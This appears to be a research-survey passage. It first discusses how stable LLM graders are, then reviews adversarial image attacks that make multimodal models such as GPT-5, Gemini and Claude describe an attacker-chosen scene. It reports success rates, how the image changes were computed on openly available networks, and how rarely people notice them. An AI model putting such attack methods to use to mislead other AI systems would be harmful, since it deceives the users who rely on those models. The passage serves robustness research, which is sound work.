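A grader that is stable on one task may not be on another. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested four graders with paraphrases, longer and shorter answers, and changes of layout. Claude Sonnet 4.5's results varied the most on student essays and the least on a test of harmful content, and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the reverse. Extra spaces and blank lines often disrupted the grading more than paraphrases did. Most of these tests used only ten items, so a score of 40% is compatible with a true rate from about 17% to 69%.

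### Pictures shown to multimodal models

Many language models now also accept images, so the original kind of attack, altering an image, can be used on them too. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) altered photographs by up to 16/255, four times the usual ImageNet budget, to make commercial models describe a different, chosen scene. They had no access to the models' gradients and computed the changes on openly available image networks. The table gives the success rates of three attacks on 100 pairs of images.

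| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 96% | 81% | 9% |
| FOA-Attack | 92% | 84% | 20% |
| The authors' strongest attack | 97% | 85% | 70% |

Claude seems nearly robust to M-Attack, but the newer attack removes most of that advantage, as adaptive attacks did for several defences of image classifiers. The 70% success rate may still understate Claude's vulnerability, because an attacker with the model's gradients could search more effectively.

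"Success" here requires only moderate similarity between the model's description and the target scene. GPT-5's descriptions contained at least one of three target keywords in 91% of cases, but all three in only 22%.

People mostly don't notice these changes. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports that participants judged about 30% of M-Attack's images at the same budget to be altered. So models that describe ordinary photographs well can still fail on pictures that look normal to most people.

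It is less clear whether more capable multimodal models are harder to fool. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), an attack that alters both a picture and its caption succeeded 69% of the time against the small models GPT-4.1 Nano and Mini, compared with 33% against GPT-5 Nano and 47% against GPT-5 Mini. The GPT-5 models were harder to fool than the GPT-4.1 models, but GPT-5 Nano was harder to fool than the larger GPT-5 Mini. The attack relies on an older image-text model, so its lower success against GPT-5 could also mean that it transfers less well to newer designs, just as M-Attack transferred less well to Claude.

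Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-VL. A version of their attack that never queries the model under attack succeeded on 53% of images for the 3-billion-parameter model and 72% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Their measure may make the smaller model look more robust than it is, because an attack succeeds only if the model describes the hidden target recognisably, and a weaker model may fail to do so because it describes pictures less well. Scoring whether the model still describes the original scene correctly would avoid this problem.

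Extra reasoning before answering has not solved the problem either. In one example from *Pushing the Frontier*, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 zoomed in on an altered picture and called part of it "glitchy", but still gave an answer close to the attacker's target. The attack that never queries its target succeeded on 64% of images against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and on 60% when the model used extended thinking. With only 100 images, that difference could easily be due to chance.
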